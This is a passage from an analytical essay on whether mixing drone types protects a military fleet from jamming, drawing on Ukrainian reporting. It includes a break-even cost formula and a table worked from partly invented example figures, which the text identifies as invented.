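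Varying one part of a drone's design may not protect a fleet if another part is the same in every drone. *Eyewitness to war* (Schwennesen, 2026) reports from a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop that Russian jamming had not defeated the drones' control links, which can switch channels. But nearly all FPV pilots depend on video, and most of the radio-controlled drones sent it by an analogue signal that is easy to jam. The larger drones combined several navigation methods, but two of the main ones, correction signals and special antennas, still need satellites, though ground beacons do not. The report is an eyewitness account and gives no success rates.

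Satellite navigation is a shared weakness in guided artillery as well. Zhuravlov says that electronic warfare has significantly reduced the effectiveness of Excalibur and Vulcano shells and GMLRS rockets. They come from different manufacturers, but all three normally steer by satellite, so firing them from several kinds of gun or launcher does not protect them. Jamming does not affect the flight of unguided shells, but they are much less accurate.

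Fibre-optic drones have no radio link to jam. They made up 70% of the drones in Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth (Vivdych 2026, *20% to 70%*). The increase shows the value of replacing a vulnerable type rather than keeping two types at once. Even a perfect radio jammer would stop at most 30% of the present mix, but it would stop none of an all-fibre fleet. The radio drones are still worth keeping because they are cheaper and more manoeuvrable, carry more explosive, and would still fly if fibre ran out. About 90% of the fibre on the market comes from China, but many of the other parts in both kinds of drone do too, and a Chinese embargo might ground both.

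Manufacturers and soldiers also say that a drone that fails in one sector may do very well in another. This is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in the claim. Nobody seems to have published the most useful evidence, a count of how many drones of each type got past the same jammer in the same week.

### A break-even sum

A second type is worth keeping if its yearly cost is less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

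C < p × L × (1 − t).

Here C is the yearly cost of the second type, p is the chance that an exploit disables the first type in a given year, L is the loss avoided if the second type still works, and t is the chance that the exploit works on both.

In 2024 Ukraine's government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones at an average of about $1,700 each. The following example uses that price, but its other figures are invented. A force that bought 100,000 drones a year would spend $170 million. Suppose that splitting the order equally between two types adds $10 million a year for training, spares, software and testing, and that losing every drone for three months would do $500 million of damage to the force. Losing half would do only $150 million, because commanders could send the rest where they were needed most.

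Adding the second type cuts the loss from an exploit against the first type from $500 million to $150 million, a saving of $350 million. But the second type also has weaknesses of its own. If both types are equally exposed and no exploit works on both, the mixed force is twice as likely to suffer an exploit as a force that uses only the first type. The loss avoided is then $500 million minus twice $150 million, or $200 million. The table shows how likely an exploit against the first type must be for the second type to pay for itself.

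| Chance that the exploit works on both | Ignoring the second type's own weaknesses | Counting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% a year | 5% a year |
| 50% | 6% a year | 10% a year |
| 90% | 29% a year | 50% a year |

Adding a second type of drone is worthwhile only if one complete failure is much worse than two partial ones. If losing half the drones did exactly half as much damage as losing them all, a second type would not reduce the average loss.

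The chance of attack needed to justify a second type also depends on how long the failure lasts. If engineers could fix the first type in three weeks instead of three months, the damage might be a quarter as large, and every percentage in the table would be four times as high. A second type that shared no exploits with the first would then need a 20% yearly chance of attack to justify its $10 million cost. A second type that shared nine in ten exploits would not be worth the money even if an attack were certain.
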